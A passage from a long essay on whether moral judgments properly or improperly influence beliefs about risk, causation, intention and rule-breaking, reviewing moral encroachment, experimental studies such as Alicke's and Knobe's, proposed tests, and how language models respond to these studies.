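In Basu's version, clothing doesn't help identify staff, because the club requires both staff and male guests to wear tuxedos. Gardiner's second reply is that statistics usually support only a belief about what is probable. If 95 percent of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, we should believe that the dead bird was *probably* yellow. The woman who concludes that the man *is* staff has similarly gone beyond her evidence. This seems right about the aviary, but it makes the comparison with rain harder to explain, since people seem to form outright beliefs from a forecast.

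Gardiner also argues that moral encroachment can require people to ignore base rates, the frequencies of a characteristic in a group. Moss allows us to believe that a randomly chosen person probably has brown eyes. Because of racism in the justice system, brown eyes are even more common among prisoners. But imprisonment is morally significant, so moral encroachment seems to forbid the same belief about a randomly chosen prisoner, even though the evidence for it is better. Basu could reply that guessing a prisoner's eye color demeans nobody, so the threshold doesn't rise. Bolinger's later paper, *Varieties of moral encroachment* (2020), points out that the different versions of the view don't all face the same objections.

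A harder case for the view is a waiter who knows that Black diners tip less on average. If he believes that the other diners will tip above average but refuses to believe that any diner will tip below average, he may be kind, but he is not reasoning well. Gardiner adds that ignoring base rates can hide injustice. If Black people are more likely to go to prison, that is a fact about the prospects of individual Black people, and anyone who wants to change that has to acknowledge it.

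One response is that the waiter should withhold the outright belief but keep an accurate credence. Bolinger and Mark Schroeder, who also defends moral encroachment, consider extending their views to credences but don't endorse doing so. Gardiner reports that others do extend moral encroachment to credences, arguing that judging that someone *probably* stole something can also hurt them and reduce them to a statistic.

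Changing a credence for moral reasons creates a problem that withholding belief does not. The woman can suspend judgment about whether the man is staff or a guest. But if she lowers her credence that he is staff from 0.91 to 0.6, she must raise her credence that he is a guest to 0.4. If she did the same for all 55 Black people in Basu's club, she would expect 22 of them to be guests, when only 5 are. Moss can avoid this result by holding that a credence can fit the evidence and still fall short of knowledge because the person might be an exception.

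Moral stakes could also make a belief easier to justify. Cassell (2024), in *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling*, considers racial generalizations for which high moral stakes seem to have this effect. Basu discusses the related problem that refusing to believe a woman who says she was assaulted can wrong her. If the risk of wronging someone raises the standard for belief, it should also raise the standard for doubt. *A Case against Radical Moral Encroachment* (2024) replies that withholding belief can wrong the person who testifies and still be justified, because the reasons for doing so may meet the higher standard.

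A lower threshold of evidence is unproblematic for actions. A university can offer a student protection at once, because leaving her in danger would be worse than taking an unnecessary precaution. But if a belief became justified just because doubting it would be hurtful, people could become justified in believing someone guilty without learning anything new about what happened.

### Base rates that people refuse to use

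In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied how people react to morally offensive statistics, which they call *forbidden base rates*. In one scenario, an insurer sets premiums for neighborhoods with different risks of fire, and the riskier ones turn out to be mostly Black. The participants most committed to racial equality were the least willing to use such statistics and the angriest at people who did. When egalitarian participants found that they had used them without realizing it, they tried to show that they were fair-minded.

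This reaction does not fit the threshold formula well. An insurer can charge for a 2 percent risk of fire without accepting that the house will burn down. The participants' efforts to prove their fairness also suggest that they thought using the figures was wrong, not that the evidence was too weak. People who discover they relied on a poor statistic usually just correct the calculation.

The reaction is closer to Basu's view that stronger statistics do not remove the moral objection. But it fits equally well with the simpler idea that some uses of accurate information are unfair. On that interpretation, racial equality plays what Douglas calls a direct role, which is legitimate because setting a premium is an action. A participant could fully accept the fire statistics and still think an insurer should not make Black families pay for the effects of past discrimination.

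But finding the statistic offensive is no reason to conclude that those neighborhoods have fewer fires. A fire department that drew this conclusion might send too few engines to the people the participants wanted to protect. Researchers could test whether people make this mistake by asking them to estimate how many houses will burn and, separately, to say what the premiums should be.

### Moving the threshold and moving the number

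When moral stakes change the threshold for acting and leave the reported probability alone, people with different stakes can still use that probability. Suppose an adviser is 80 percent confident that a medicine is safe, but reports 60 percent because she is worried about the harm it might do. For one patient, taking an unsafe medicine would be twice as bad as missing a safe one, so he should take it only if it is at least about 67 percent likely to be safe. He should therefore take the medicine, but if he relies on her report, he will refuse it. If she had reported 80 percent, he would have chosen correctly, and a patient with more to lose could still have applied a higher threshold. So moral stakes may properly change how much confidence people require before acting, but not the probability they report. Exaggerating the danger of an activity because it seems immoral is wrong for the same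 reason.

Rudner would object that choosing a number to report is itself a value judgment, and Steele and Douglas argue that scientists often can't avoid such judgments. They are probably right, but a scientist who has to weigh the consequences of error when choosing how to report her confidence can still try to report it accurately. The disagreement with those who extend moral encroachment to credences is deeper, because they think moral considerations can affect whether a judgment of probability is justified. Gardiner rejects moral encroachment, and so denies that moral stakes change how much evidence a justified *belief* requires. She could still accept that they change how confident the woman needed to be before handing Franklin her coat check.

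## When moral reaction distorts factual judgment

People sometimes exaggerate a danger because they disapprove of the person responsible for it, and they make similar mistakes about causes, consequences and states of mind. These mistakes are hard to prove because wrongdoing is often evidence about the factual question. To show that a moral reaction has distorted people's judgments, an experimenter has to change the moral details of a story without changing anything relevant to that question.

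### Cocaine or a present

Alicke (1992), in *Culpable Causation*, told 174 students about John, who hits another car and injures its driver while driving at about 40 mph in a 30 mph zone. He is hurrying home to hide something from his parents, either an anniversary present for them or a vial of cocaine. Each story also included another cause of the crash. The students completed the sentence "The primary cause of this accident was", and the table shows how many of the 29 in each group named John.

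| Other cause of the crash | Hiding a present | Hiding cocaine |
|---|---|---|
| Oil on the road | 19 | 28 |
| A branch covering the stop sign | 16 | 24 |
| The other driver ran a stop sign | 8 | 17 |

Overall, 49 percent named John as the cause when he was hiding a present and 79 percent when he was hiding cocaine. A commenter on Econlib (2016) objected that a man with cocaine at home may also be a more reckless driver. Alicke kept John's speed the same but did not say that he was sober, so the students could have inferred this. The question also made them choose a single cause. When they rated how far John caused the accident, from 0 to 10, the averages were much closer, at 5.70 for the present and 6.50 for the cocaine. His motive may therefore have mainly affected which cause they picked. But the law against cocaine does not exist to prevent collisions, so breaking it is a poor reason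 to pick John over a driver who ignored a stop sign.

Another of Alicke's experiments leaves less room for inference. In this story, a man dies after his business partner poisons him, and a coroner reports that he also had a liver disorder, caused by either alcoholism or diabetes. In one version, the coroner states that the disorder and the illness behind it had "absolutely nothing to do with his death". Students who read that version still rated alcoholism as a cause at about 2.9 out of 10 on average, compared with about 1.7 for diabetes. Across all versions, the averages were 5.69 for alcoholism and 5.06 for diabetes.

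Causal facts mattered much more than moral ones in this experiment. The poisoner's rating relative to the other causes changed by nearly 6 points depending on whether the man would have died without the poison, and by 0.8 points depending on whether the poisoning was deliberate.

### Children left alone

In *No Child Left Alone* (2016), Ashley Thomas, Kyle Stanford and Barbara Sarnecka tested whether moral disapproval affects estimates of risk. Participants read about children left alone for less than an hour, such as a 10-month-old asleep in a cool car in an underground garage. The mother was away either because a car had knocked her unconscious or because she had gone to work, to volunteer for a charity, to relax or to meet a lover. Participants rated the danger to the child while she was away on a scale of 1 to 10. The average rating was 6.99 and the most common was 10, according to UC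 Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016).

Participants thought the child was in less danger if the mother had had an accident than if she had left on purpose, and in the most danger if she was meeting a lover. Their ratings of how wrongly she had behaved followed the same pattern, ranging from about 3 out of 10 for the accident to nearly 8 for the lover, according to GBH's *Why do we judge parents for putting kids at perceived but unreal risk* (2016).

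Sarnecka argues that children left on purpose are almost certainly safer than those left by accident, because the parent can give them a phone or go over the safety rules. But a reader commenting on Schneier (2016), *Confusing Security Risks with Moral Judgments*, pointed out that emergency services coming to help an injured mother might look after the child. The comparison with the accident therefore doesn't isolate the effect of moral disapproval. Comparing the planned absences with each other is more informative, since a mother can prepare as well for meeting a lover as for going to work. Participants might still have inferred that a mother who leaves a baby to meet a lover is generally careless, and so less likely to have fastened the car seat properly.

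That inference doesn't explain the results when the researchers replaced the mothers with fathers. Participants treated a father's absence for work much like an accidental one, but not a mother's. It is hard to see why a child would be safer because the parent at work is the father. The difference was small, though, and Thomas wanted to replicate it before putting much emphasis on it.

O'Connor, Relihan and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments Impact Perceived Risks From COVID-19 Exposure*, asked 841 participants to rate risks that a person's motive could hardly affect. In one story, Joe gets stuck in an elevator for 25 minutes with five strangers. He is on his way either to help an elderly neighbor whose air conditioner has stopped working in dangerous heat, or to buy cocaine. Participants rated the risk of catching COVID-19 from that exposure alone. Across six such stories, they rated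 the risk higher when the motive was bad, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Participants might have pictured the cocaine buyer without a mask, but otherwise the motive was irrelevant to the risk. So disapproval probably can inflate an estimate of risk, though it did so only slightly in this experiment.

Even a small bias matters if it affects official advice. In July 2020 the Texas Medical Association published a chart that ranked going to the beach as riskier than sitting in a doctor's waiting room, although outdoor spaces were already widely known to be safer. O'Connor and colleagues suspect that the experts who made such charts were partly judging which activities people ought to do.

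### Making the facts agree

A person who thinks executions are wrong in themselves but also prevent murders faces a hard choice, which becomes easy if executions don't prevent any murders. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, argue that people often escape moral conflicts by bringing their beliefs about an act's consequences into line with their view of the act itself, which psychologists call *moral coherence*. After reading an argument that capital punishment is wrong whatever its consequences, people were less likely to believe that it deters crime. O'Connor and colleagues report that the change in moral views also affected beliefs about how likely the state is to execute innocent people.

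This is the clearest example of Ben's mistake, in which he inferred from a policy's wrongness that it had killed many people. An argument that sets consequences aside provides no information about deterrence. Readers could have taken the argument as a sign that well-informed people oppose the death penalty, but that would be very weak evidence about murder rates.

In a preregistered experiment with 1,500 people in the United States, Barron, Becker and Huck (*Motivated Political Reasoning*) found that moral values influenced factual beliefs, but financial incentives to distort those beliefs did not. The influence of values depended on people's existing political leanings, so it tended to push the two sides further apart on the facts.

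### Bad people

In a *halo effect*, an overall impression of a person affects judgments about their separate qualities, as when voters assume that a likable candidate must understand economics. Strohmaier and Kneer's *Are Bad People More Culpable?* tested a moral version of this in five experiments with 1,446 participants, who read about directors whose decisions had a harmful side effect. Participants thought that morally bad directors acted more intentionally, knowingly and recklessly than good ones, and that failure had been more likely when the director was bad. Legal professionals showed the same effects as lay people.

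Keys and Pizarro, by contrast, found no significant overall effect on judgments of intention when they varied whether the chairman was nice or nasty, so the influence of character may depend on the story. That influence may be partly reasonable, because a person's record can be evidence of how much care they take. But the record isn't evidence about risks that the person's conduct doesn't affect.

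### Judges and the severity of harm

Criminal law generally treats a defendant's state of mind, or *mens rea*, as separate from how much harm the defendant did. Whether someone broke a vase intentionally should not depend on what the vase was worth. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017), in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, tested whether professional judges keep the two separate. They gave 32 French judges a story about a mayor who approves a new highway after an adviser warns him that construction will harm the environment. The mayor says he doesn't care about the environment at all. In one version, the construction temporarily disturbs animals, and in the other it kills them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges' average agreement that he harmed the environment intentionally was 3.33 when the animals were disturbed and 5.18 when they died.

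Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde point out that the mayor breaks the same norm in both versions, so the breach alone can't explain the difference. But the adviser tells him beforehand how bad the harm will be. A mayor who knowingly lets animals die to speed up traffic reveals more about his priorities than one who lets them be disturbed for a while, though he says he doesn't care, which should leave little to infer. Knobe's moving default also fits the result, because people would expect more reluctance from someone about to do greater harm. And the researchers didn't ask the judges to answer as they would in court, so the experiment doesn't show that the judges would misapply a legal definition.

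The side-effect effect persisted in a separate experiment in which 36 judges, with an average of 17 years' experience in law, read both of Knobe's chairman stories. Even after seeing the cases side by side, 78 percent gave different answers about harming and helping.

Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues (2020), in *Not as Bad as Painted?*, suspected that some people saw no environmental harm in temporarily disturbing animals, and so had good reason to deny that the mayor harmed the environment intentionally. Among 80 German law students, the averages were 4.20 for the milder version and 4.95 for the worse one, a barely statistically significant difference. When the researchers excluded five students who said that no harm had occurred, the milder version's average rose to 4.50 and the difference was no longer significant. But they had asked whether harm occurred only of students who had already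 denied that the mayor acted intentionally, so excluding some of them was bound to raise the average. Among 80 lay people the effect was larger, and excluding the one person who saw no harm made no difference.

Their second experiment was a better test because it used four new stories in which both versions involved clear harm. In one, patients lost either a tenth of their hearing or all of it. Neither the 194 law students nor the 200 lay people gave reliably higher ratings of intention for the worse outcomes. However, the law students rated the harm almost as high in the milder versions (5.44 out of 7) as in the worse ones (5.75), so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of severity. It remains uncertain whether greater harm by itself leads legal experts to see more intent.

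### Judging a risk after the accident

A person is negligent if they take a risk that a reasonable person would have avoided, so a court has to decide how great the risk appeared before anything happened. *Mental states* (Kupfer, 2026) describes a study by Kneer and Machery in which participants judged someone more careless when the harm was severe than when it was minor. Participants also recommended harsher punishment for severe harm, even after the researchers controlled for perceived negligence. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because people who know an accident happened tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand.

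Some increase in the estimate can be reasonable. Suppose a judge thinks it equally likely that a balcony had a 1 percent or a 10 percent chance of collapsing during a party, which gives an average estimate of 5.5 percent. If the balcony collapsed, Bayes' theorem raises the judge's credence in the higher figure from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91,

and the average estimate to about 9.2 percent. The evidence is the collapse itself, so the estimate should be the same whether or not anyone was hurt. If an engineer establishes that the chance was 1 percent, the collapse gives the judge no reason to revise it. Nor does it change what the host could have known before the party.

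Researchers quoted on the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care tested several ways to reduce the bias and found two promising: having an expert state the probability, and having people consider other ways things could have turned out. Thomas and her coauthors expected participants to exaggerate the danger to a child less if they could condemn the mother in a separate answer, but this increased the exaggeration. Asking participants to list what might happen to the child made no difference. O'Connor and colleagues asked about risk before morality and found only small effects, but they did not test the reverse order, so the question order may not explain why the effects were small.

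### Breaking the rules

Moral views also affect whether people think someone has broken a rule. In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023) gave 127 law students in Ireland stories about rules with either a good or an evil purpose. In one, a king sets a speed limit of 30 kilometers an hour, either to make the roads safer or to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. When someone went against a rule's good purpose, students' agreement that the person had broken the rule rose by about 2 points on a 7-point scale, whatever the rule's text said. Going against an evil purpose made no reliable difference.

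This could be good interpretation. Courts sometimes depart from the literal meaning of a law to serve its purpose. An Irish law required citizenship applicants to have lived in the country continuously for a year, and the High Court read this as ruling out even a day trip abroad. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading as too literal and allowed up to six weeks of travel. Someone who thinks only decent purposes deserve such respect could defend the students' answers, and the influence would then be constitutive. But the answers are wrong if the question is only what the rule maker enacted. An anthropologist describing the king's law would have to treat its purpose the same way whether it was kind or cruel.

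In later experiments, people's answers also depended on whether the person they were judging was to blame for something unrelated to the rule. This is much harder to defend, because a driver's character has no bearing on how fast they were driving. Flanagan and colleagues found that people departed from the text more under time pressure and less when they had time to reflect. Reflection may correct a hasty moral reaction, but it doesn't establish that the literal reading is right, since the Court of Appeal had plenty of time to reflect and still rejected that reading.

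### When people approve

People don't always regard the influence of morality on belief as a fault. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2020) reports three studies of what people think someone ought to believe when the evidence conflicts with a moral obligation, as when it suggests that a friend is guilty of a crime. Participants often thought that moral considerations could justify a belief that the evidence did not support. They required less evidence for morally beneficial beliefs than for morally risky ones, which is a form of threshold influence. Sometimes they also treated a belief's moral value as a separate reason to hold it, even when they recognized that the evidence was poor.

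Participants in the other experiments might therefore endorse some of their own moral bias. But approving of a belief doesn't make it accurate. Cusimano and Lombrozo cite research in which people who searched for evidence without bias, and changed their minds when they found it, had more accurate beliefs and solved problems better. Beliefs that help make themselves true are an exception. An athlete who is sure she will finish a race may try harder, which makes her more likely to finish, but a loyal friend's belief that a man is innocent doesn't affect whether he committed the crime.

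## Tests for telling proper influence from error

Suppose money disappears from a shop, the evidence points to an employee, Sam, and his friend Ruth denies that he stole it. She could say that Sam only took wages the owner had wrongly withheld, that he is too honest to steal, or that it would be terrible to condemn an innocent man. She could also say that the real cause of the loss was the manager, who broke the rules by leaving the safe open. Moral considerations play a different role in each defense, so each needs a different test.

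### Five tests

The *meaning test* is for influences that someone claims are constitutive. An influence passes if competent speakers would accept the moral difference as a reason for the different verdict. Most would agree that the unpaid wages bear on whether Sam stole the money, even if they think he did steal it. If Ruth said that he didn't steal it because the owner is a snob, they would think she had changed the subject.

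The *evidence test* asks whether the influence disappears once people know the facts it indicates. Sam's honesty is a good reason to doubt that he took the money, but it should carry no further weight once a clear recording shows who did. If H is the claim, M is the moral fact and F is the facts that M was standing in for, a purely evidential influence requires that

P(H | F and M) = P(H | F).

Alicke's students failed this test when they rated alcoholism as more of a cause of death than diabetes, although the coroner had said neither contributed. Before people know the facts, moral judgment should also influence their non-moral judgments no more than the evidence justifies.

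To pass the *threshold test*, an influence must leave the credence unchanged and increase with the harm an error would do. Ruth can reasonably want stronger proof before the police charge Sam than before the owner changes the locks. But if the police and the owner each ask her how likely it is that Sam took the money, she should give them the same answer.

The *relevance test* is for selective influence, which passes if it leaves people's view of the underlying structure unchanged. Ruth may call the manager the cause of the loss, as long as she accepts that the money would still be there if the thief had stayed at home.

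Finally, in the *reflection test*, the person considers both cases together and decides whether they still endorse the influence. Ruth would compare Sam with a stranger who had the same record and faced the same evidence. Passing shows only that the person endorses the influence, which doesn't make it proper if it fails the other tests. Failing suggests that the influence conflicts with the person's own standards.

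An influence only has to pass the test that matches the defense someone gives for it. For example, Sam's unpaid wages don't have to be evidence of anything. If no defense succeeds, the influence is distorting.

| Judgment | Moral influence | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The angler was cruel | A fish's pain matters | Meaning | Passes |
| The chairman acted intentionally | The side effect was harmful | Meaning or evidence | Probably passes, but many people abandon the difference when they compare the cases |
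| The professor caused the pen shortage | Only the professor broke a rule | Relevance | Passes if people still see that the assistant's pen would have been enough |
| The drug is safe enough to use | A mistake could kill someone | Threshold | Passes if the reported probability stays the same |
| The child was in danger | The mother was meeting a lover | Evidence | Probably fails |
| The sentence is ungrammatical | It describes a cruel act | Meaning | Fails |

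### The chairman and the gray shirt

The chairman's case is hard because people may not be answering the same question about the two stories. *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries* reports four experiments on how people interpret such questions. When the side effect was good, participants thought they were being asked whether helping was the agent's intentional action, or why he acted. When it was bad, they thought they were being asked whether he acted intentionally, knowing that harm would follow. If that is what the questions mean, "no" for the help and "yes" for the harm are both correct, and someone who thought morality had nothing to do with intention could give both answers.

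Guglielmo and Malle's *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* fits this explanation. When participants could choose among several descriptions of what the agent did, they rarely described even a bad side effect as intentional, and they distinguished between causing it intentionally and causing it knowingly. People who are asked only whether the agent caused it intentionally may therefore say yes partly because they can't answer "knowingly" instead.

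So the chairman case passes the meaning test only with a qualification. People give the badness of the harm as a reason for their different answers, but it may be a reason to interpret the question differently, not to apply a moral standard to the chairman's attitude. The evidence test can't justify the whole effect either, because participants' answers still differed when they thought the chairman wanted the harm and the help about equally.

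The professor case is also hard because the relevance test is too easy to pass. Suppose someone picks Mark as the cause of the footpath collision because his gray shirt broke a silly rule. They may fully accept that another shirt would have made no difference, so they have the causal structure right, but they have still chosen badly. Leaving that structure unchanged is necessary but not sufficient. The factor they select must also matter for what the person asking wants to do. A parks department that wants fewer collisions cannot use a fact about shirts, but an official who has to record every breach of the rules can.

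### Seeing both stories

Several researchers have applied what amounts to the reflection test to the side-effect effect. Pinillos, Smith and colleagues, in *Philosophy's New Challenge*, gave 221 students both chairman stories on one sheet and asked them to choose among four combined answers. Forty-eight percent said that only the harm was intentional, 39 percent that neither was, 9 percent that both were, and 4 percent that only the help was.

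To find out whether comparing the stories had changed people's answers, Pinillos and colleagues needed to know how many would have given the usual pair of answers if they had read each story alone. In separate groups at the same university, 78 percent called the harm intentional and 18 percent called the help intentional. At least 60 percent would therefore have given the usual pair (78 minus 18, as with the German sample), so the fall from 60 to 48 percent may understate the change. But the groups had only 81 and 82 students, so the 60 percent minimum could easily be ten points too high. The fall in the share who called the harm intentional, from 78 to 57 percent, is harder to attribute to chance.

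Other studies give different figures. According to *Experimental philosophy and individual differences*, only about a third of Nichols and Ulatowski's participants gave the usual pair of answers, while a third called both side effects intentional and a third called neither intentional. By contrast, most of the French judges who saw both stories answered differently about the two side effects. The procedures also differed, since Nichols and Ulatowski's participants answered about each story right after reading it and couldn't revise their first answer after reading the second.

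The order of the stories can also affect the answers. Feltz and Cokely (2007), in *An Anomaly in Intentional Action Ascription*, tested 67 students and then another 94. Both groups distinguished harm from help, but they rated the harm as more intentional when they read about it first. The effect was statistically significant only for women, though Feltz and Cokely say a larger sample might reveal it in men. The order of the stories isn't evidence about the chairman, so at least one order must have distorted people's answers. Pinillos and colleagues avoided part of this problem by showing both stories before asking any questions, and 48 percent of people gave the usual pair of answers in each order.

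So the side-effect effect passes the reflection test for many people and fails it for many others. Some people who give the usual answers must therefore have noticed the similarity between the stories.

### Whether reflection corrects or confuses

Pinillos and colleagues also tested whether people who think more carefully show a weaker effect. They gave 870 students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

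Among students who answered the chairman question before the puzzles, 79 percent of those who then solved none called the harm intentional, compared with 65 percent of those who solved at least one. Among students who solved at least one puzzle, doing the puzzles first made no difference to answers about the harm, but it raised the share who called the *help* intentional from 18 to 34 percent. Of the 41 students who did the puzzles first and solved all three, 65 percent of those who read the harm story called the harm intentional, and 56 percent of those who read the help story said the same of the help.

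Pinillos and colleagues reject Knobe's view that the usual answers reflect competence with a single concept of intentional action, because people in a better position to judge give those answers less often. But seeing both stories made people less willing to call the harm intentional, while doing the puzzles first made successful solvers more willing to call the help intentional. If careful thought only removed a moral bias, we would expect it to lead people toward the same answer each time. Pinillos and colleagues also warn against treating the more careful group's answer as correct, since "intentionally" may have more than one meaning and the stories may leave too much unspecified.

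Some philosophers trust considered judgments more than quick ones, a position that Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) call the reflection defense in *On Second Thought*. This policy is sensible for the bat-and-ball problem, where anyone can check the answer by adding up the prices, but less obviously so for questions about what a word means. A person who stops to think about grammar may change the correct "between you and me" to "between you and I". Similarly, someone who compares the chairman stories may reason that morality can't matter to a question about a man's mind, and so abandon an answer that followed the ordinary meaning of the word.

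This is a reason to ask people why they changed their answer. Someone who says they had been angry with the chairman is correcting a distortion, while someone who says the stories ought to match is applying a theory, which may be wrong.

### When people disagree about a word

The meaning test relies on competent speakers, but Nichols and Ulatowski's results suggest that competent speakers may disagree about what "intentionally" means. Moral considerations could properly affect the answers of someone whose concept includes a moral standard, but should not affect the answers of people who take the word to mean just "knowingly" or just "on purpose". A researcher therefore has to apply the test to each meaning separately, not just ask whether most people accept the influence.

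Knobe (2026), in *Conflicting Intuitions*, offers a different explanation of split answers to long-standing philosophical questions. He argues that the conflict is mostly within each person, not between people. In his main example, a town that wants to stop loud parties forbids making music at home after midnight within 50 feet of another person. A woman who comes home late and sings to herself almost inaudibly violates the text of the rule but not its purpose. Knobe reports that he immediately felt drawn to say both that she broke the rule and that she didn't.

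Data from Flanagan and colleagues' study of rules support this explanation. Each participant judged four cases in which a rule's text and purpose conflicted, and most followed the text in some and the purpose in others. In another experiment Knobe describes, the chance to win money by giving the same answer as someone else made participants follow the text more often. The prize gave them no new information about the rule, so people's final answers can depend on more than their intuitions about the case. Knobe calls the evidence indirect and inconclusive, and limits his claim to questions with a long history of debate.

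If "intentionally" works in the same way, a student who ticks "neither" may still be somewhat inclined to call the harm intentional. Researchers could test this by asking people how much they agree with each answer, instead of making them choose one.

### When a concept needs changing

Competent speakers can also agree on a bad concept. Until 1991, English law generally held that a husband could not rape his wife, and many people would have accepted marriage as a reason not to use the word "rape". Under the meaning test, the influence of their views about marriage would have counted as constitutive.

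This shows a limit of the test, but not that it gives the wrong result. The test can show that people are applying a concept consistently, but not whether they should have that concept. Believing that a husband could not rape his wife also didn't justify distorting other facts, such as whether she had refused.

The philosopher Sally Haslanger uses *ameliorative* inquiry to ask which concepts we should have. She considers what purposes a concept could legitimately serve and which version would serve them best, even if that version differs from what speakers have in mind. In 2000, she proposed a definition of "woman" that includes being socially subordinated, because she wanted a concept that would help fight injustice. One objection is that a woman who escaped subordination would no longer count as a woman. A revision can therefore serve one purpose and fail others. Changing the law on rape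 was easier to defend, because the old exception defeated the law's purpose of protecting people from sex they had not agreed to.

Someone could propose replacing "intentionally" with "on purpose" and "knowingly". Whether the chairman harmed the environment or helped it, he would then have done so knowingly but not on purpose. This would make reports about people's minds clearer, but it wouldn't show that people who used the old concept had made a mistake. A reformer also has to announce the change. If she tells people that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, without explaining that she means "on purpose", many will think she is excusing him.

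### What the answer is for

People who ask whether the chairman acted intentionally may want to know what he will do next, whether to blame him, or whether he has committed a crime. The best answer can depend on which of these they want to know.

Uttich and Lombrozo defend the traditional view that people attribute mental states in order to predict and explain behavior. To predict the chairman's behavior, a conservation group needs to know that he will accept environmental damage for the sake of profit. If the group hears that he damaged the environment "intentionally" and concludes that he wanted to, it will wrongly expect him to destroy a forest even at a loss.

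Trying to predict what others will do may also give people a reason to suspect intention too readily. Oda (2023), in *Is the Knobe effect due to error management?*, considers whether the effect arises because failing to recognize a dangerous person is worse than suspecting a harmless one. If so, people might call a harm intentional on fairly weak evidence. By the threshold test, if there is a 20 percent chance that the chairman will do more damage, the conservation group may take precautions, but it should not tell its members that he probably will do more damage.

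A neighbor whose well the program has polluted may want to know whether to blame him. It matters to her that he knew about the damage and went ahead without a good enough reason, and whether a reason is good enough is partly a moral question. A sense of "intentionally" that includes a moral judgment therefore suits her purpose. But if she calls the harm intentional partly because it was wrong, she can't use the intention as a further reason to think it was wrong.

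A court has to decide whether the chairman had the state of mind the offense requires, and legal systems define intent differently. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced the criminal law of many American states, distinguishes acting purposely, which means consciously aiming at a result, from acting knowingly, which means being aware that the result is practically certain. By that standard, the chairman harmed the environment knowingly but not purposely. German law also recognizes a weaker form of intent, in which the defendant foresees a result as possible and accepts it. A judge could find that the chairman intended the harm in this sense, which is why Prochownik and colleagues think the side-effect effect is compatible with some legal criteria.

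Someone who doesn't know why the question is being asked can answer it without using the word "intentionally". They can say that the chairman knew the program would damage the environment, was not trying to damage it, and went ahead because he wanted the profit. The conservation group, the neighbor and the court could all use that answer, and people who disagree about how bad the damage was could still agree that the answer is true.

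## What language models do

Most of the language models tested call the chairman's harm intentional and his help unintentional, as most people do. The results for causes, probabilities and grammar are more mixed. Researchers usually give a model the same story many times, and its answers can differ because it picks each word partly at random. A setting called the *temperature* controls the randomness. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most probable word, and at a higher one it picks less probable words more often.

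### Early models

In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) ran 14 of the Many Labs 2 studies on an OpenAI model commonly known as GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each. In six of the studies, at least 99 percent of the runs gave the same answer to a central question, which left too little variation for the planned analysis. Park and colleagues called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of opinion as uniformly as if they had one correct answer.

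The chairman study was one of the six. All 520 runs with the harm version gave him the most blame possible, and 516 of the 520 with the help version gave him the most praise possible. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, 94 percent of the harm runs still gave the most blame, but 96 percent of the help runs gave no praise. The order of the options also determined the model's account of its own politics, which was strongly conservative in more than 99 percent of runs with one order and strongly liberal in more than 99 percent with the other.

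These uniform answers were about blame and praise, so they don't show whether GPT-3.5 treated the harm as intentional. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, asked four newer models about both intentionality and blame or praise, collecting 100 responses from each. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 always said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and never that he helped it intentionally. Llama 2 Chat 70b showed the same pattern less strongly. Claude 2.1 also gave the chairman 3 out of 6 for praise every time.

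These models gave the majority's answer but did not reproduce the disagreement that Knobe found among people. The lack of variation is not very surprising, because a hundred runs of one model are more like one person answering repeatedly than like a hundred people. But someone who used a model to find out what people think would wrongly conclude that everyone agrees.

### Recognizing the story

Knobe's experiment is famous, so a model trained on text from the internet has probably processed many discussions of it and could be repeating a known result. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *HumanStudy-Bench*, a project that reran 12 classic studies on ten models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used both of Knobe's 2003 experiments, with his original numbers of participants.

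They scored each model on whether its answers supported the same conclusion as the human data. If p is the probability that people show an effect, given their data, and q is the same probability for the model, the basic form of the score is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

which is the probability that both show the effect or neither does. If p is 0.99 and q is 0.95, for example, the score is about 0.94.

Four of the models averaged 0.968 on Knobe's study. Their average was still 0.924 after the researchers reworded the stories, and 0.916 after they replaced names with general descriptions. The average over all the models and all 12 studies was only 0.397, so the side-effect effect is unusually easy to reproduce in language models.

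Liu and colleagues also asked models to name the source of the stories. DeepSeek V3.2 identified Knobe's study in every run and GPT-OSS 120B in only 5 percent of runs, but both scored above 0.99. A model can therefore show the effect without being able to name the study. It might still have learned the pattern from discussions of the experiment, and could have applied it to the reworded stories because they kept the structure of the originals.

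The score is also limited because it measures agreement about whether an effect exists, not about its size. A model that always called the harm intentional and never called the help intentional would score about as well as one that reproduced Knobe's figures of 82 percent for the harm and 23 percent for the help.

### Causes and fault

In a 2023 project called MoCa, Allen Nie and colleagues compared people and language models on stories about causation and moral responsibility. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) lists factors that they identified as affecting people's causal judgments, including whether an event broke a norm, whether the outcome needed every event or just one, whether a person acted or failed to act, and which event came last. Nie and colleagues found that models weighed such factors differently from people.

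In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult test questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 45 percent of the causal judgment questions correctly. It got 44 of 45 wrong when the expected answer was "ambiguous", which resembles the early models' tendency to give one definite answer where people disagree. It also sometimes missed the effect of norms. In stories where people tend to say that Zoe caused the outcome and Alice did not, the model said that both did.

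Whether this last answer is a mistake depends on the question. If the outcome needed both women's actions, the model's answer was right about the causal structure and only failed to select the cause most people would pick. A test that counts the majority's answer as correct does not distinguish this failure from a false belief about what would have happened without Alice.

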